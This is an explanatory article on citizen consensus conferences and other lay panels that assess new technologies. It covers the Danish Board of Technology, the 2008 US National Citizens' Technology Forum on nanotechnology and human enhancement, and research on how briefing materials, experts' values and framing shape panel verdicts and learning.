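# Citizen panels on unfamiliar technologies: what lay deliberation shows about judging futures nobody has lived in

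## How lay panels on new technologies work

A lay panel is a group of non-experts who study an issue, put their own questions to experts and give a considered judgment. Denmark held the first such panel on a new technology, gene technology, in 1987, and organisers in Britain, Australia, Canada, the United States and elsewhere have since copied or adapted the method. Panels have considered genetically modified food, nanotechnology, synthetic biology and geoengineering. The panelists usually know little about the subject when they start, and often nobody has yet lived with the technology they are judging. Political scientists use the wider term mini-public for any small group chosen to resemble a population and asked to deliberate.

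The usual reason for asking people so early comes from a problem that David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can change its course easily, because few firms have invested in it and nobody's daily routine depends on it. But nobody knows yet which changes will be needed, since the harms have not appeared. Years later, when the harms are plain, factories, laws, habits and careers have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city council in 1900 could have shaped its streets however it liked but had no way of foreseeing the smog and suburbs that cars would bring, and by 1970, when both were well known, it could change very little.

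A lay panel lets members of the public judge a technology early, while it is still easy to change. Its effects are still uncertain at that stage, as Collingridge's dilemma describes, so panelists must judge from descriptions. They rely on briefing materials, which are the documents, talks and scenarios that other people prepare for them before and during the discussion.

### Why Denmark added lay people to technology assessment

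Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely consequences, meant to inform public decisions. An assessment of a new crop might estimate its yields, its effect on wild plants and its cost to farmers, and identify gaps in the law that covers it. Specialists can do this work alone. But when reproductive biotechnology became controversial in Denmark at the start of the 1980s, policymakers and opinion leaders commonly thought it needed thorough public debate. Their calls for debate led to the creation of the Danish Board of Technology in 1986 and the Council of Ethics in 1987. The law required both to stimulate debate as well as give advice.

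The Board took its best-known method from American medicine. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks, 2005) traces it to the consensus development conference, a 1977 format in which expert panels assessed medical technologies. The Danes put lay citizens at the centre instead, with two aims that don't require the panelists to be right about the science. According to Hendriks, they wanted to show policymakers the social setting in which a technology would arrive and to encourage informed public discussion.

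Klüver (1998), who organised such panels at the Board, argued in *Consensus conferences and technological animals* that lay people who make up their minds on their own premises do as good a job as an ethicist. He added that they have a political credibility no single academic can get. He was praising his own method, and the comparison with ethicists is hard to test. But the claim about credibility helps explain why a legislature might want such a panel, since a member of parliament can dismiss a professor more easily than fourteen constituents who have given up several weekends.

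Technology assessment is called "participatory" when lay people take part. The term spread in policy circles from the 1990s, according to the Open University course text *Consensus conferences*. The approach rests on the idea that citizens should have a say over technologies that change their society and that their taxes often fund.

### A consensus conference, step by step

In a consensus conference, the Danish format, about 15 panelists prepare over two weekends, question experts in public and write an agreed report. Hendriks estimates that organisers need six to eighteen months to set one up.

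The process starts with the choice of topic. Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology* describes how the Board asked members of parliament, organisations, businesses and citizens for ideas every year. Its governors picked 20 from well over 100 suggestions, the staff wrote a two-page report on each, and the governors then chose six or seven projects. For 2002 they had 172 suggestions and chose six. Only one or two projects a year became consensus conferences, because the format suits only some questions. *Consensus Conference*, the Board's own description of the method, says that a topic must be currently relevant to society, have limits that organisers can define, require expert knowledge, and involve unsettled attitudes. The question of whether employers may use genetic tests meets all four requirements, but the question of whether a bridge will bear a given load does not involve unsettled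 attitudes.

The Board also held conferences on subjects past the early stage that Collingridge's argument favours. Its list of 22 conferences from 1987 to 2002 includes human genome mapping (1989) and gene therapy (1995), which almost no panelist had encountered, but also air pollution, fishing, noise and the private car, which every Dane knew from experience. The method is therefore not specific to unfamiliar technology.

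The next step is to form a steering group, which Hendriks calls an external advisory committee. It oversees the selection of citizens, the list of possible experts, the briefing materials, the choice of facilitators and relations with the press. Practitioners disagree about who should sit on it. Hendriks describes a committee of academics, specialists in public participation and the least partial experts on the subject, with interest groups joining in some cases. The encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences* describes one that spans the full range of opinion about the technology, so that members can catch each other's bias in the material. Hendriks acknowledges that including interest groups makes the process more vulnerable to partisan pressure, but reports that it also gives those groups a stake in the process. Critics charge that whoever appoints the committee steers the panel.

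To recruit a panel in the Board's example, staff invite 1,000 randomly selected citizens over 18 and then pick 14 from those who want to come, aiming for as wide a mix as possible of age, sex, education, occupation and region. The panel is not statistically representative, because people with no interest in the subject or no free weekends drop out before the selection, and 14 people are too few to represent a country anyway. The procedure does produce a varied panel with few ties to the organised interests. The 14 members of the 1999 Australian conference on gene technology in food included an artist, a stockbroker, an engineer, a tarot reader and a furniture maker.

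The panel then meets for two preparatory weekends. Panelists read the briefing materials and get to know one another, but their most important task is to write the questions that the conference will address. They also choose the experts and interest-group representatives who will answer them, from a list that the organisers supply. *Consensus Conference*, a guide from the British participation charity Involve, emphasises that citizens take the initiative and define the key points of the debate. At the first British conference, on plant biotechnology in 1994, the panel of sixteen included a road sweeper, an airline pilot, an A-level student and a retired engineer. Over two weekends, they settled on seven key questions, Times Higher Education reported at the time.

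A facilitator helps the panel throughout. Hendriks says this person should be impartial, professionally trained and, like the panelists, not an expert in the subject. Some conferences split the job between a facilitator, who works with the citizens, and a chairperson, who keeps the speakers to the rules.

The conference itself is a public event. The Board held the 1995 one on gene therapy in a Copenhagen theatre, and Hendriks mentions parliament buildings and audiences of fifty to a hundred. On the first day 12 to 15 experts give talks in answer to the panel's questions, covering financial, biological, legal, social and ethical aspects. On the second morning the panel asks individual experts to clarify or go further, and the audience may ask questions too. Then the experts and the audience take a break and the panel writes. It has a first draft late that evening, small groups rework the answers,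 and the panelists look for wording that all of them can accept. On the last day they present the document to the experts, the audience and the press. (The Board counts three days where Hendriks counts four. The conferences of 1995 and 1999 both ran over four dates.)

Experts may correct factual errors and clear up misunderstandings in the panel's final report but, in the Board's words, "have no influence on the attitudes expressed by the panel". This rule assumes that someone can tell a factual error from an attitude, which is much harder with a word like "safe" than with a boiling point. The panel must also reach consensus on the report, which *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a later critical evaluation, distinguishes from the result of a majority vote or a negotiation. Organisers elsewhere have loosened this requirement. In its toolkit for public involvement, Health Canada allows either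 an absolute consensus, which must satisfy every dissenter, or a general one, in which the report notes the disagreements.

Finally, the Board sends the panel's document and the experts' written contributions to the members of parliament. Parliament does not have to act on the document.

### The 1987 conference and what parliament did

The first conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, is also the one most often cited as a success, because parliament declined to fund gene technology on animals in a national research programme after the panel reported. Parliamentary papers confirm the decision but are less clear about the panel's role in it.

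In November 1986 the government proposed a biotechnology research programme with a budget of 500 million kroner. The committee on scientific research finished its scrutiny on 7 May 1987. Its report, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (1987), stated that the programme could not support genetic manipulation experiments on humans and higher animals. Work on higher animals could be funded only at the level of cells. The committee also set aside 3 million kroner for public information and technology assessment in 1987 and 6 million for 1988, and put the Board of Technology in charge of the money.

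Parliament adopted the amended programme on 21 May by 103 votes to 6. In that day's debate (Folketinget, *Anden (sidste) behandling af beslutningsforslag nr. B 44*, 1987), the Social Democrat Jytte Hilden welcomed the limit on animal research. She recalled meetings around the country where the thought of "fantasy animals" had frightened audiences, and she credited the change partly to the time members had had for discussion. Hilden did not mention the panel. Elisabeth Bruun Olesen of the Left Socialists, one of the two parties that voted against the programme, cited a gene technology conference that the Board had just held, evidently this one. She said its participants had disagreed about gene technology but had all come to have doubts after hearing so many questions go unanswered. She concluded that parliament should hold a public debate first and spend the money later.

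At least one member had the conference in mind on the day of the vote, and the committee did limit animal research. But the committee had written that limit two weeks earlier, and Olesen's "just held" does not establish whether the panel had reported by then. The committee had also heard from the environmental group NOAH, which wrote in March asking it to put public money into ecological research and leave commercially attractive plant and livestock breeding to industry. The evidence supports only the claim that the panel may have added weight to a decision that was already forming.

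Later cases are similar. Parliament decided against food irradiation, except for dry spices, after the 1989 conference on the subject. The Board credits its conferences with helping to bring about a ban on genetic testing for jobs and insurance. Heierbacher describes a 1992 ban on blood tests as a condition of employment and says it was "partly due to" the conference. A much stronger claim would be hard to support. Members of parliament were not very impressed. In a European study that she cites, 75% of them knew of consensus conferences and about half of those had attended one, but only 13% of those who knew the method, or about one in ten of all members surveyed, thought it sometimes led to parliamentary debates or initiatives. Timing was part of the problem, because the Board's reports often arrived years before parliament took up an issue or a few months after it had decided.

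The government dissolved the Board as a public body in 2011, after more than 20 consensus conferences, and it continued as a private foundation (Gakhal and Chen, 2020, *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods*).

### Three other formats

Most other lay panels on technology follow one of three designs. A citizens' jury hears witnesses on a set question and gives a verdict, often by vote. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample, brief its members, let them discuss the issue and survey them again. A public dialogue, common in the United Kingdom, is a series of facilitated workshops whose organisers report the public's hopes and concerns.

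| Format | Usual size | Selection | Output | Agreement required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | About 15 | Random invitations or advertisements, then choice for variety | Report in the panel's own words | Yes, as far as possible |
| Citizens' jury | 12 to 25 | Choice for a mix that resembles the community | Verdict on a set question | No, a vote is common |
| Deliberative poll | Often several hundred | Random sample | Opinions measured before and after | No |
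| Public dialogue | Varies widely | Recruitment for variety | Organisers' account of hopes and concerns | No, and no verdict |

The formats also differ in who writes the questions and conclusions. Consensus conference panelists write both themselves. In a deliberative poll, the researchers write the questionnaire and compute the result. The poll provides numerical results from a sample large enough to support some statistical inference. A consensus report gives reasons and conditions, but does not show how strongly each member held the view or who gave way late in the deliberations.

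Organisers mix these designs. Hendriks compares the consensus conference with the German planning cell, in which several groups of about 25 people follow the same programme and the conveners combine the results. One Bavarian project on consumer protection in 2001–2002 used eighteen such cells and 425 citizens. It involved more people than a consensus conference but gave them less control, because the commissioning body and the conveners fixed the topics and speakers in advance. An American experiment in 2008 tried to keep the Danish format with a larger number of participants.

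### The National Citizens' Technology Forum of 2008

The National Citizens' Technology Forum (NCTF) was a set of six linked consensus conferences on nanotechnology and human enhancement. Researchers at Arizona State University and North Carolina State University ran it in March 2008 with funding from the National Science Foundation. Participants considered the highly unfamiliar question of how nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science might together extend human abilities, for instance through implants that link a brain directly to a computer or devices that travel through the bloodstream to detect cancer cells.

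The official account is *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008). The six sites were universities in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California. Each recruited its own panel through newspaper and internet advertisements, asked applicants about their backgrounds and possible conflicts of interest, and tried to match the panel to the make-up of its community. Every panelist received the same 61-page background document before the first meeting. Researchers at the Arizona centre drafted it, and two outsiders reviewed it for accuracy, balance and readability: Ida-Elisabeth Andersen, a project manager at the Danish Board of Technology, and David Rejeski, who directed the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies at the Woodrow Wilson Center.

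The panels met in person for one weekend at the start of the month to discuss the document and raise their concerns. Panelists from all six sites then joined nine two-hour online sessions, where they typed to one another in real time. Five experts came to some of these sessions to answer questions: a specialist in the law and ethics of the life sciences, a researcher on brain implants, a specialist in the federal regulation of medical technology, the director of a nanotechnology centre, and a philosopher of science. At the end of the month each panel met for a second weekend, agreed on recommendations and wrote its own report. Nobody tried to produce a single national consensus. Panelists who completed the process received $500.

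The American version added online sessions so that one process could run across the continent. The six panels had the same briefing document and the same experts, and they spent eighteen hours together in these sessions, so six matching recommendations would not amount to six independent findings.

American forums of this type also differ from Denmark's in purpose, as they have mostly been university research and demonstration projects with no formal place in policymaking. To collect data, the organisers asked every panelist to fill in a long questionnaire online before the first meeting and another soon after the panels finished their reports, though not everyone completed the second. The questions covered factual knowledge, opinions on enhancement, trust in others and panelists' confidence in their own ability to take part.

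Writers describing the forum give its size as 74, 85 or 86, mostly because they counted at different moments. *Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb 2011) gives the fullest breakdown. More than 350 people applied and the organisers selected 89, all of whom completed the first questionnaire. Four never came, which left 85 at the first meeting. Another 12 did not complete the second questionnaire, most of them because they had dropped out before the final weekend, so Cobb could compare answers before and after for at most 73 people. The 74 in the official report is probably the number who finished the process, including one who skipped the last questionnaire, though this is an inference from the arithmetic. None of these figures yields 86, which may be a slightly different count of the people at the first meeting.

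All but two of the dropouts were white, and they were disproportionately wealthy and highly educated, so by Cobb's account the remaining group was more diverse and more representative than the original one.

The panelists were still volunteers. Hamlett and colleagues call the result "a truly national, informed, deliberative public assessment", but the panel represented the country geographically, not politically. Of the panelists first selected, 44% called themselves Democrats, 36% independents and 9% Republicans. The organisers could hardly have chosen many more Republicans, because only 11 of the more than 350 applicants were Republicans, and about eight of those were among the 89 people selected. Cobb reports that attempts to attract more non-Democrats failed, and that the skew among the volunteers ruled out a random draw. The panel did resemble the country in its unfamiliarity with nanotechnology,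 as 58% had heard nothing or just a little about it beforehand.

The other main limit is that the NCTF had no control group, so the questionnaires can show that 73 people changed their minds over a month, but not what changed them. To isolate the forum's effect, researchers would need similar people, randomly assigned, to answer both questionnaires a month apart without the briefing or the discussion. Cobb calls the design quasi-experimental and says that anticipation of the event and conversations with friends and family during the month could also have changed opinions. Each site also had its own facilitators for the in-person weekends, who may have run the discussions differently. Even a comparison with a control group would measure only the combined effect of the briefing document, the experts, the other panelists and the pressure to agree.

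## How experts and briefing materials shape the verdict

Panelists depend on documents and speakers that the organisers pick, so organisers can influence a verdict without telling anyone what to think. For instance, they can leave an option out of the briefing or give one speaker the last word. The documents and the speakers each have a usual safeguard.

| Input | Who usually controls it | Usual safeguard |
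|---|---|---|
| Text of the briefing | The organisers, or specialists they hire | Outside reviewers, or a steering group whose members disagree about the technology |
| Options and examples | Whoever drafts the briefing | Panelists write their own questions |
| List of experts | The organisers and the steering group | Panelists choose witnesses from the list |
| Order and speaking time | The organisers | A chairperson keeps speakers to agreed rules |
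| Experts' answers | The experts | Panelists ask follow-up questions the next day |
| Corrections of fact | The steering group beforehand, the experts at the end | Experts may correct facts in the panel's report but not its attitudes |

Researchers have recorded how people's opinions changed as they read a briefing in stages. But most of the evidence on the choice of experts comes from survey experiments on people reading alone, and there is very little evidence on speaking time or the correction of errors.

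### Who writes the briefing

*The Balance Between Expertise and Authority in Citizen Engagement About New Biotechnology* (Castle, 2006) describes a 2002 Canadian exercise on two genetically modified animals that regulators had not yet approved. They were a salmon that matures faster because it has extra growth hormone, and a pig that is less harmful to the environment because it needs no supplement in its feed. Castle and his colleagues recruited 1,365 people in eight cities, in groups of 30. Participants answered individually, in booklets and on wireless keypads, and gave no joint verdict, so they were not a lay panel in the full sense. But the researchers measured opinions at each stage of the briefing, which is not possible with questionnaires given only before and after a conference.

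Experts developing the animals helped supply the descriptions and the known risks and benefits. Consumer researchers advised on whether lay readers would find the text palatable. The team then tested it on citizens, asking whether it told them enough to decide about buying the product. The citizens wanted more detail, but research on the animals was not far enough along to provide it. Castle mentions no reviewer who opposed the animals. By comparison, the NCTF's organisers sent their document to two outside reviewers, and some consensus conferences include critics of the technology on the steering group.

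Participants rated each animal three times: after hearing only its name, after reading a description, and after reading about benefits and risks. They used seven-point scales, such as bad to good, and said how likely they were to buy the product. Ratings of the salmon fell after the description, when people began to expect that it would taste bad. Its ratings returned to their starting level after the text on benefits and risks, as some participants worked out that faster growth could mean a lower price. Ratings of the pig rose after the description and stayed up. An organiser who stopped after the description would have reported that information turned people against the salmon.

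The comparison between the two animals is less reliable. The first text on the pig explained its environmental benefit, while the salmon materials introduced the growth hormone first and the possible advantages later. Participants also considered the pig before the salmon, so the order could explain some of the difference. The organisers could have checked this by having half the groups start with the salmon.

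The questions also limited what people could say. A participant who wanted a ban on the salmon until ecologists had studied it could write that in the booklet, but the scales recorded only approval and willingness to buy. Castle acknowledges that this kind of exercise is hard to separate from market research.

### Knowing a subject and representing it

Castle distinguishes expertise on a subject from the authority to represent it to the public. Expertise means knowing the subject, or at least reporting accurately what specialists know. A speaker has authority when listeners give her words more weight than their content justifies. For example, a plant scientist may correctly tell a panel that a modified crop cannot breed with its wild relatives. If the panelists then adopt her opinion that farmers should grow the crop, or assume that the ministry will follow her advice, they are relying on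 an authority that her knowledge does not give her.

According to Castle, organisers take care over accuracy but pay much less attention to how far participants trust the source of the information. The public trusts academics more than companies, so people may read an academic's text less critically and respond more favourably than they would if a company had supplied it. An outside reviewer checking the text for errors would not notice this problem. Castle's study cannot show how large the effect is, because all 1,365 participants got their information from academics.

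The effect may also depend on what people think will happen to their answers. Castle distinguishes an "engagement", in which organisers inform people and listen to their views, from a "consultation", in which participants must also know that somebody is about to take a specific decision and wants their views on it. People in an engagement can easily mistake the academics for representatives of the decision-makers. Organisers can reduce this confusion by saying at the start who will decide, and when. Castle would still keep trusted sources, because he thinks the public would not stay involved without them.

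Experts and panelists can also misunderstand what their conversation is for. Merkelsen (2011), in *Risk communication and citizen engagement*, uses the Danish consensus conference to argue that two opposing models of dialogue lie behind the enthusiasm for deliberation. They differ on how equal the two sides should be and on what the dialogue should achieve. Suppose a toxicologist comes to explain a risk and hopes the panelists will leave only as worried as the evidence warrants. A panelist may expect the toxicologist to be open to persuasion too. Both could leave disappointed even if the exchange was polite and accurate. Merkelsen's argument is conceptual, so it doesn't establish how many experts or panelists hold either view.

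Powell (2011) argues that organisers and experts hold unexamined ideas about what an "ordinary citizen" is, and that these ideas reinforce the divide that such exercises should reduce.

### Balanced information can divide its readers

A steering group that has agreed on a balanced briefing might expect it to have no effect on opinion, or to bring people closer together. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) tested this in an online experiment in December 2006 with 1,862 American adults, more than 80% of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology.

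The researchers measured each person's cultural outlook on two scales, one from hierarchical (comfortable with authority and fixed social roles) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist to communitarian (putting the group's claims first). About 1,500 people then read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. About 350 others read the definition and two more paragraphs, in random order. The paragraph on benefits covered examples such as food containers that kill bacteria, new medical treatments and cheaper energy. The paragraph on risks covered harm from breathing in tiny particles, damage to the environment and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then compared the risks with the benefits on a four-point scale, with higher scores more favourable to nanotechnology.

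The extra information barely changed the overall mean, which was 2.66 without it and 2.65 with it, but it shifted two groups in opposite directions. Hierarchical individualists scored 2.65 without the information and 2.81 with it, while egalitarian communitarians scored 2.73 without it and 2.57 with it. Kahan and colleagues attribute the split to cultural cognition, people's tendency to believe that activities they admire are also safe and useful. Individualists who like free markets have a reason to doubt claims that would justify regulating industry, while egalitarians who blame industry for inequality have a reason to accept them.

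The experiment also found that informing people who had known little about nanotechnology did not make them more favourable to it on average. The journal version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, likewise reports no support for the idea that familiarity produces approval. A popular prediction had been that the public would become more favourable as it learned more, because polls had found that the few people who knew about nanotechnology liked it. In this sample, 81% of the people who already knew about it expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, against 47% of everyone else. But they were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and the internet, which knowing about nanotechnology can hardly explain. Organisers therefore have little reason to expect a well-briefed panel to be supportive.

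The divisions were small, however. Both groups moved by 0.16 on a scale from one to four, and their averages stayed between "risks slightly outweigh benefits" and "benefits slightly outweigh risks". The measure was also a single question, and Binder (2011) identifies problems with summing up people's views of a new technology this way.

A follow-up in 2007 used seven questions and reproduced only part of the result. About 800 people took part in its first stage, and half of them read short arguments for and against suspending nanotechnology development until scientists knew more about the risks (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009, *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*). Individualists who read the arguments were less worried than those who did not, and communitarians were more worried. The gap between hierarchs and egalitarians did not widen significantly. When the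 researchers controlled for party, prior knowledge and fear of environmental risks, neither cultural scale significantly predicted opinion among people who had read the arguments, but fear of environmental risks did. That fear may come from a person's cultural outlook, so the analysis does not refute the theory. The safer conclusion is that people interpret balanced material in line with how they already feel about technological risks.

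### Who makes the argument

In the second stage of the 2007 experiment, another 800 people read the same two arguments, this time attributed to invented policy experts at major universities. Each expert's profile included a photograph and a list of books. One had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood* and another *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. The researchers had already tested the profiles on other participants, who could infer the experts' values from them.

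The cultural outlook of the expert making each argument influenced readers more than the arguments alone. When an egalitarian expert wanted to suspend the development of nanotechnology and a hierarchical expert wanted to continue it, egalitarian and hierarchical readers moved further apart. When the experts swapped arguments, egalitarian readers became more favourable to nanotechnology than hierarchical ones. When experts of both outlooks were equally likely to appear on either side, the gap almost disappeared. The results for individualists and communitarians were similar but weaker.

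Organisers usually balance a witness list by inviting, say, an industry scientist to speak for a technology and an environmental campaigner to speak against it. This is fair to both sides, but each speaker's values match the expected position, which is the arrangement that widened the gap in the experiment. Kahan and Rejeski recommend experts of varied outlooks on each side. An organiser could, for example, add an engineer from industry who worries about safety and an environmentalist who thinks the technology will help.

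But such people may be hard to find, and inviting them because their position is unusual could mislead panelists about what most experts think. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, since real witnesses seldom show their politics as plainly as the invented experts did. Still, it suggests that whoever chooses the witnesses has considerable influence, even if every expert is honest and competent.

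Letting panelists choose the witnesses reduces that influence but does not remove it, because they choose from a list somebody else drew up. They may also prefer experts who seem to share their values. The Danish format does widen the range of speakers by including stakeholders and policymakers as witnesses, according to *The Danish Consensus Conference*.

How experts disagree may also matter. NC State University's *Nuance or Conflict?* summarises research by Andrew Binder and colleagues on news stories about emerging technologies. When the stories emphasised conflict among scientists, people who accept scientists' authority were more likely to see the technology as risky. Binder points out that scientists who disagree often add caveats and nuance. An organiser who stages the expert session as a debate between two camps could lose them. Follow-up questions let experts explain how far they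 differ.

### Examples, frames and corrections

A briefing on a broad technology has to use examples, and Kahan's group found that the choice of examples affects opinion. In April 2008 they gave 1,600 people balanced information about nanotechnology but emphasised different uses. Individualists saw more benefit, and egalitarians and communitarians saw more risk, when the text featured consumer goods, but this difference disappeared when it featured government monitoring of pollution. Texts about alarming problems that nanotechnology might solve, such as arsenic in groundwater or attacks with biological weapons, made readers think nanotechnology itself was more dangerous. A text about companies making money from environmental clean-up did not reduce the division, although the researchers had hoped it would appeal to everyone.

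Schütz and Wiedemann (2008), whom Kahan and Rejeski cite, also found that people judged the risks of nanotechnology differently when they read about multinational companies instead of small and medium-sized ones. Cobb (2005), in *Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology*, found consistent framing effects in a national survey experiment.

The NCTF's briefing covered human enhancement. A briefing about sunscreen and water filters could well have led to a different discussion and different recommendations. Panelists who write their own questions can ask about uses the briefing left out, but only if they know or suspect those uses exist.

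Facts don't necessarily counteract the way an issue is framed. In experiments on carbon nanotubes and genetically modified food, Druckman and Bolsen (2011, *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies*) found that an argument with factual evidence was hardly more persuasive than one without it. Once people had formed a clear opinion, they also interpreted new facts to fit it. If panelists behave the same way, the documents for the first weekend matter more than their length suggests, because most panelists receive them before forming an opinion, while the experts speak at the public conference after the panelists have discussed the subject for two weekends.

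Timing matters for corrections too. In *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (2015), Bolsen and Druckman studied attempts to cast doubt on scientific findings for political ends, again taking nanotubes as an example, along with hydraulic fracturing for gas. Warning people in advance made such attempts less effective and led people to give more weight to findings on which scientists agree. These results suggest that organisers should tell panelists about disputed claims during the preparatory weekends, before anyone has built an argument on them, rather than leave every correction until the panel has written its report.

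### Experiments inside deliberating groups

Few researchers have varied the briefing within a group deliberating about a technology. PytlikZillig and Tomkins (2011) reviewed public engagement on nanotechnology and wrote that nobody could yet say which forms and features of engagement suit which purposes, or why.

*Prompting Deliberation about Nanotechnology* (PytlikZillig, Hutchens and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies that varied the information, the instructions and the opportunity for discussion. Theories of deliberation and education typically predict that well-organised information and discussion will help people learn, but the results were mixed. There was some evidence that discussion helped women's knowledge more than men's. People who enjoy thinking hard learned more, but the experimental changes mostly affected them in the same way as everyone else.

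The same research programme also looked at opinions. In *Deliberative Public Engagement with Science*, PytlikZillig, Hutchens and colleagues report that the average participant became slightly more cautious about nanotechnology over a semester. Of the features they varied, prompts to think critically and the format of the information influenced attitudes most consistently. The study resembles a citizen panel more closely than Kahan's experiments do, and it suggests that presentation still matters when people have weeks to think. But the researchers did not vary the witnesses, so they did not test whether experts' values sway a deliberating group as strongly as they swayed Kahan's subjects.

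Cost is one likely reason for the gap, because comparing two briefings takes many panels and even six are expensive to run. Panelists influence one another, so a researcher must count each panel, not each person, as one observation. Suppose the NCTF's organisers had given one briefing to three randomly chosen sites and a different briefing to the other three. There are 20 ways to pick three sites out of six, so even if the briefings made no difference, all three panels with the first briefing would be more favourable than all three with the second one time in 20. A smaller difference between the two groups would be impossible to tell from chance.

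### From solitary readers to panels

Participants in Kahan's 2006 experiment spent about ten minutes on the whole questionnaire and could not question anyone. A panelist who distrusts a claim can ask where it came from, who paid for the research and whether another expert agrees. She also has to explain her own view to people who may not share her values. These differences could make the effects found in survey experiments weaker on panels.

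Kahan and colleagues expected division to be stronger outside the laboratory, because people normally choose news and commentary that suit them. That argument does not apply well to a panel, where everyone gets the same documents and hears the same witnesses. But panelists spend much longer with the experts than survey participants do with a photograph and a book list. In that time they may notice that an expert is more careful than they had assumed, or decide that he shares their values, and nobody has measured which effect matters more.

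The panel's composition also affects how far a division among readers would change a verdict, which matters for a panel as politically lopsided as the NCTF's. If a panel of 15 had 12 egalitarian communitarians and three hierarchical individualists, and each group shifted by 0.16 in its own direction, as in the 2006 experiment, the panel's average would fall by about 0.1 on the four-point scale. With equal numbers of each, the average would not change, but the members would disagree more and might find it harder to write a joint report.

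Survey experiments have an advantage over the questionnaires that organisers give to panels, because they can compare separate groups. Kahan and colleagues did this because people who answer the same question twice may report a change of mind to seem open-minded. Panelists who have just spent two weekends with the organisers may feel more pressure to seem open-minded, and may report some changes out of politeness.

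The survey experiments are therefore good evidence about which inputs organisers should watch, especially the choice of examples and the match between experts' values and their positions, but poor evidence about how much a particular panel's views would shift. Kahan and Rejeski warn that their results do not translate directly into practical strategies, and they call for field experiments with real experts and actual scientific data.

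## How much panelists learn, and whether the learning drives their judgment

Organisers often present a panel's verdict as the opinion the public would hold if it knew more. Cobb quotes Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, who study deliberative polls, as saying that a deliberative exercise should reveal what people would think if they considered an issue more seriously and knew more about it. A panel can do this only if its members learn something and then use it when they judge. There is fairly good evidence that they learn, at least in the short term. It is much less certain that they use what they learn, and a factual quiz is a poor way to find out.

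### Two ways to score six questions

NCTF panelists answered the same six multiple-choice questions in questionnaires before and after the forum. Three questions were about the meanings of "nanotechnology", "nanoscience" and "transhumanist" (a person who favours using technology to overcome human limits). The other three were about the technologies themselves, including which developments to expect soon. After each question, panelists said how confident they were in their answer or that they had guessed.

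Cobb calculated two scores from these replies. The simple index is the number of correct answers, from 0 to 6. The weighted index gives 2 points for a correct and very confident answer, 1 for a correct answer given with less confidence, 0 for a correct guess and −1 for a confident wrong answer, so it runs from −6 to 12.

Suppose a panelist answers three questions correctly with high confidence, answers a fourth correctly with less confidence, guesses the fifth correctly, and gets the sixth wrong while feeling sure of her answer. On the simple index, which counts correct answers, she scores 5 out of 6. On the weighted index, she gets 2 points for each of the first three answers, 1 for the fourth and none for the guess, and loses 1 for the error, so she scores only 6 out of 12.

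The averages for the 71 panelists with scores at both times were as follows.

| Index | Possible range | Before the forum | After the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0 to 6 | 3.97 | 5.27 |
| Weighted | −6 to 12 | 3.72 | 8.96 |

Both increases are statistically significant. Cobb argues that the simple index may overestimate learning because it counts lucky guesses. The average more than doubled on the weighted index, which corrects for this, and he writes that this measure shows a deeper effect of deliberation on learning. Part of the contrast comes from the scales, though. Panelists started with four of the six answers right, so their simple score could rise by only two points. On both indices, the average gain was a little under two-thirds of the maximum possible gain. Relative to the initial spread in panelists' scores, the weighted gain was still larger, at about 1.4 standard deviations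 against 0.8.

The weighted index also combines knowledge with confidence. A panelist who guessed five answers correctly before the forum and gave the same answers very confidently afterwards would go from 0 to 10 points, while her simple score stayed at 5. She has probably learned something, since she now knows what she had only guessed. But after a month of studying a subject, people may also feel they ought to be sure of it. After the forum, the averages imply that panelists were very confident about at least 3.7 of their 5.3 correct answers.

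Some of the gain may come from the test itself. Panelists had seen the questions before the discussions began and could look for the answers in the 61-page briefing. They took the second test soon after the forum, so it does not measure what they remembered a year later. The NCTF also had no control group, so nobody knows how much retaking the test raised scores.

Hamlett and colleagues describe the result as "significant substantive learning". The quiz supports that for basic concepts and the general state of the field, but it doesn't cover much of what the panelists later wrote about. For example, all six panels brought up regulation of these technologies in their reports, and some wanted to strengthen the Food and Drug Administration. None of the six quiz questions was about how regulation works.

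### Why the scores did not predict opinions

If learning drives judgment, the panelists who learned most should differ in their opinions from those who learned least, or should have changed their minds more. Cobb reports in his results section that neither index explained panelists' opinions or the changes in them, but he does not print the analysis. In his conclusion, he writes that opinion change was "infrequently correlated" with factual knowledge, which suggests that he found a few exceptions.

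He could also have missed a modest relationship. With 71 people, a correlation must reach about 0.23 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Most panelists scored near the top of the simple index after the forum, which left little variation in knowledge to compare with their opinions.

If the finding is right, Cobb thinks the most likely explanation is that the six questions tested the wrong facts. Knowing how often brain implants fail, what they cost and who can read the data might give people a reason to support or oppose them, but knowing what "transhumanist" means does not. To test this explanation, researchers would need to ask about the facts each opinion plausibly depends on, then see whether the people who learned those facts changed their minds.

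The opinions may instead rest mainly on values. Two panelists may learn that an enhancement will cost more than most families can afford. One concludes that the government should pay for it so that everyone can have it, and the other that public money should go to treating disease. They have the same information and could still disagree after another month of discussion.

The explanation that would most trouble organisers is that panelists don't use what they learn. They might form a view early, from the tone of the briefing or from an expert they like, and then learn facts that don't change it. Druckman and Bolsen's experiments make this plausible, because people in them interpreted new facts to fit opinions they already held. If this is true of panels, a much cheaper exercise could produce the same verdicts. Cobb found little sign that panelists were moving further towards the majority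 opinion in their own group, but they could have ignored the facts in other ways.

Knowledge could also push people in opposite directions, as balanced information did in the 2006 experiment by Kahan and colleagues. If this happened among NCTF panelists, the best-informed would end up on both sides, and knowledge would seem to have no effect even though every panelist had used it. The data offer slight evidence of this. Many panelists had no opinion at first on whether the benefits of using nanotechnology for human enhancement would exceed the risks, and by Cobb's account they later divided about equally between the two sides.

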